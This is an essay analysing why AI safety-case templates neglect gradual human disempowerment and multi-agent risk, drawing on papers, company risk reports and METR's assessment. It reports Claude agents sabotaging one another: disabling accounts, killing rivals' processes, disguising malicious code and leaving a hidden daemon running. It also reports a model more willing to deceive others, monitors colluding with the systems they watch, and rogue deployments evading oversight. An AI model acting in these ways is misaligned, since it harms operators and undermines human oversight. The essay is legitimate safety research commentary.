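Human attackers have already exploited tests and monitors designed for one agent at a time. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a spying campaign, GTG-1002, in which Anthropic's monitoring failed because attackers divided harmful work among several agents.

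Some research on groups of AI agents does support claims in existing templates, however. Hammond and colleagues point out that many proposals for making AI safer, including debate and control, rely on several AI systems. A safety case based on debate fails if the debaters secretly cooperate, and one based on control can fail if the monitor cooperates with the system it is monitoring. A developer making either case could therefore use research on detecting collusion, such as *Colosseum* (2026), which presents a way to audit it. Research on conflict between rival companies' agents supports no claim in the templates. If supporting a claim in the templates attracts research, work on collusion should have grown faster than work on conflict. Comparing the two would be a better test than measuring the growth of multi-agent research as a whole.

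### Which came first, the neglect or the templates

The founding papers on both threats appeared 10 and 11 months after Clymer and colleagues published the first framework for AI safety cases in March 2024, but the ideas are older. In the paper on gradual loss of influence, Kulveit and colleagues cite Korinek and Stiglitz (2018) for the argument that AI could replace workers across nearly all mental tasks, whereas earlier machines took over narrow ones. They also cite Paul Christiano (2019) on AI labour too fast and complex for people to oversee. In the paper on groups of agents, Hammond and colleagues cite 2020 work by Critch and Krueger and by Dafoe and colleagues for the point that agents aligned with different people can still come into conflict.

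Researchers had known about both threats for more than three years before the first template, but neither had attracted much work. Hammond and colleagues call multi-agent risks "systematically underappreciated and understudied", which they attribute to the rarity of advanced multi-agent systems and the many unsolved problems with single agents. Kulveit and colleagues write that two other scenarios, deliberate misuse and an abrupt takeover, have motivated most work on existential risk from AI, including governance research such as a 2024 paper by Buhl and colleagues. On their account, people already had those two scenarios in mind when they wrote the rules and tests. Neither group blames safety-case templates for the lack of research.

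Research on both threats grew after the templates appeared, at least in absolute terms. *Why do we need social singularity?* names three other accounts from 2025, by Kasirzadeh, by Krook, and by Ishizaki and Sugiyama, that share the idea of gradual disempowerment. Four papers are a small literature, but none was written to support a safety case. More researchers studied groups of agents. *Colosseum* cites at least four other papers on collusion between AI agents, and the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey of the field, added a section on multi-agent work.

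It is less clear whether either threat gained a larger share of the field. The survey contained about 800 links in 2025, up from about 300 in 2024, partly because the reviewers looked harder. A threat with 3 papers in 2024 would have needed 8 in 2025 to keep its share.

The survey also shows that paper counts are a poor measure of effort inside companies. It lists 34 papers on tests of general capabilities, 13 on autonomy and 11 on whether models understand their own situation, but only 6 on biological and chemical weapons, even though Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all list such weapons as severe risks. Some of the best tests for weapons may be too dangerous to publish, and the survey's categories differ in breadth. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, according to the post that introduced the survey. Still, the figures don't suggest that published research closely follows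 company lists.

International agreement on research priorities doesn't provide an independent measure either. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of an April 2025 meeting of more than 100 people from 11 countries, but it drew partly on research agendas from AISI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so a threat that those organisations left out started at a disadvantage. People who study groups of agents had some opportunity to argue for that research later, since Alan Chan and Adam Gleave, who both worked on the Cooperative AI Foundation's report, contributed to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

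Funding is harder to divide by threat. AISI's 20 grants on risks to society could cover parts of both threats. Among the Alignment Project's 60 awards, the one to economists who study incentives for AI systems comes closest to multi-agent risk.

### Rival agents at Anthropic

Some of the most detailed experiments on groups of agents come from Anthropic, which counts against the view that AI companies study only what they have to defend. Anthropic based one experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use. It told three copies of a Claude model to rewrite the same piece of software on a shared machine, each in a different programming language. The copies started with no information about each other.

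The agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work, and disguised malicious code as another agent's. Some runs ended when one agent locked the others out, and some when all but one gave up. In other runs, the agents worked out that they had conflicting instructions, removed their malicious code and asked a person to intervene. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that it had "behaved badly with the cloaked daemon", a hidden program it had left running.

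Newer models usually settled the conflict better. Anthropic ran 120 trials per model. With Mythos 5, 98% of trials ended in a truce, while most trials with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never ended. But Mythos 5 agents sometimes locked the others out first and restored their access later. In real use, serious damage might already have happened by then.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report has no pathway for conflict between agents. Under the report's definitions, a form of misalignment counts as known once Anthropic has reason to think it exists, which would include sabotage it had already observed. Anthropic then argues that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model in the Anthropic* (2026), a blog post about the report, explains the reasoning, which is that the models' known misbehaviour goes no further than trying to do a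 good job at their task. The fights over programming languages fit that description well, since each agent was trying to finish its own rewrite.

That is some reassurance about hidden aims, but not about how much damage agents could do. Two agents working for different hospitals or banks could do a lot of harm for equally ordinary reasons, and being better at finishing tasks would make them more effective at doing harm.

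The way Anthropic adds up risk is a second problem. According to Mowshowitz, the report defines misalignment as a property of one computation that one model performs in a given context. The total risk therefore includes a disguised attack on another agent but not a reasonable choice, even if thousands of copies make that choice at the same moment and a market or computer system collapses. Mowshowitz also cites the researcher Nate Soares's example of an AI that is careless when it creates other agents. Such an AI could leave misaligned agents behind without being misaligned itself under the definition.

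Anthropic has also used a group to test a single model. In February 2026 it put Claude Opus 4.6 in an environment with other participants and told it to pursue a narrow goal single-mindedly. SOFX's *Anthropic safety report finds AI model assisted chemical weapon development in testing* reports that the model was more willing to manipulate or deceive the others than earlier models from Anthropic and its competitors. A report on Opus 4.6 can easily include this evidence about the model's character, but it has no obvious place for the results of many such agents acting together.

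### METR's assessment of whole companies

An assessment can cover a whole company rather than a single model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) does this for Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The evaluators had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how staff used and monitored them.

METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning agents running autonomously without human knowledge or approval. It examined what harm the agents could do, whether they might try, and whether safeguards would stop them. It concluded that they plausibly could have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them very hard to shut down. This question covers agents working together against a company, but not indirect ways of undermining human control, in which people come to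 depend on agents that all run with permission.

In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR described the purpose of these assessments as finding out whether the industry poses a significant near-term risk of losing control of frontier AI systems. That purpose probably explains much of their narrow focus, since a rogue deployment could happen within months, while gradual loss of influence might take decades. An assessment with this purpose can therefore exclude a threat because it would develop too slowly, even when the assessment is no longer limited to one model and one release.

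### Who does the research

The two threats differ in how much companies have contributed:

| | Gradual loss of human influence | Groups of AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Founding paper | January 2025 | February 2025 |
| Authors affiliated with an AI company | None of 6 | 9 of 44 |
| Research at Anthropic | Data on AI use and the labour market | Experiments with groups of Claude agents |
| Pathway in Anthropic's August 2026 report | None | None |

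The nine authors in the third column were at Google DeepMind, Anthropic or Meta, though that doesn't mean their employers endorsed the report. Some researchers have also worked on both topics. Jan Kulveit led the paper on gradual disempowerment and helped write the one on multi-agent risks. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who wrote another of the 2025 accounts of gradual loss, advised on the multi-agent paper.

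Outside researchers have a theory of how people could gradually lose influence to AI, but no company's safety argument contains a test for it. A company can collect some of the relevant evidence without using it to judge risk. Anthropic, for example, has an economics team that studies AI's effects on work and regularly publishes data on how people use its models. The August report mentions this team among the benefits of having Anthropic at the frontier, but doesn't use the data to support any claim in its assessment of misalignment. The data also show only what work people give to AI, not how much influence they lose by doing so. Kulveit and colleagues list estimating the degree of disempowerment among the research that still needs doing.

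The gap is narrower for groups of agents, and the timing of the company research suggests that practical need was a cause. Such groups were rare in early 2025, but by August 2026 Anthropic was using many agents at once to look for security flaws and had seen its own agents get in each other's way. It also has a commercial reason to fix this, because customers will pay for agents that can work together on a project. None of this applies to gradual loss of influence. Companies that sell AI labour gain from the process Kulveit and colleagues describe, at least at first, and Anthropic writes that it is "strongly incentivized" to have its models replace as much of its own technical staff's work as possible.

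Mowshowitz worries that a company that picks out three main threats will neglect the rest, which is close to the view that omission reduces research. Anthropic's list covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, and he finds it odd that cyberattacks are missing. Yet Anthropic does a great deal of work on cybersecurity, including a project that scans open-source software for flaws. Victims of cyberattacks want protection, and tests produce results within hours. Gradual loss of human influence has no such victims or quick tests, and it would probably be hard to study inside a company even if Anthropic added it to the list.
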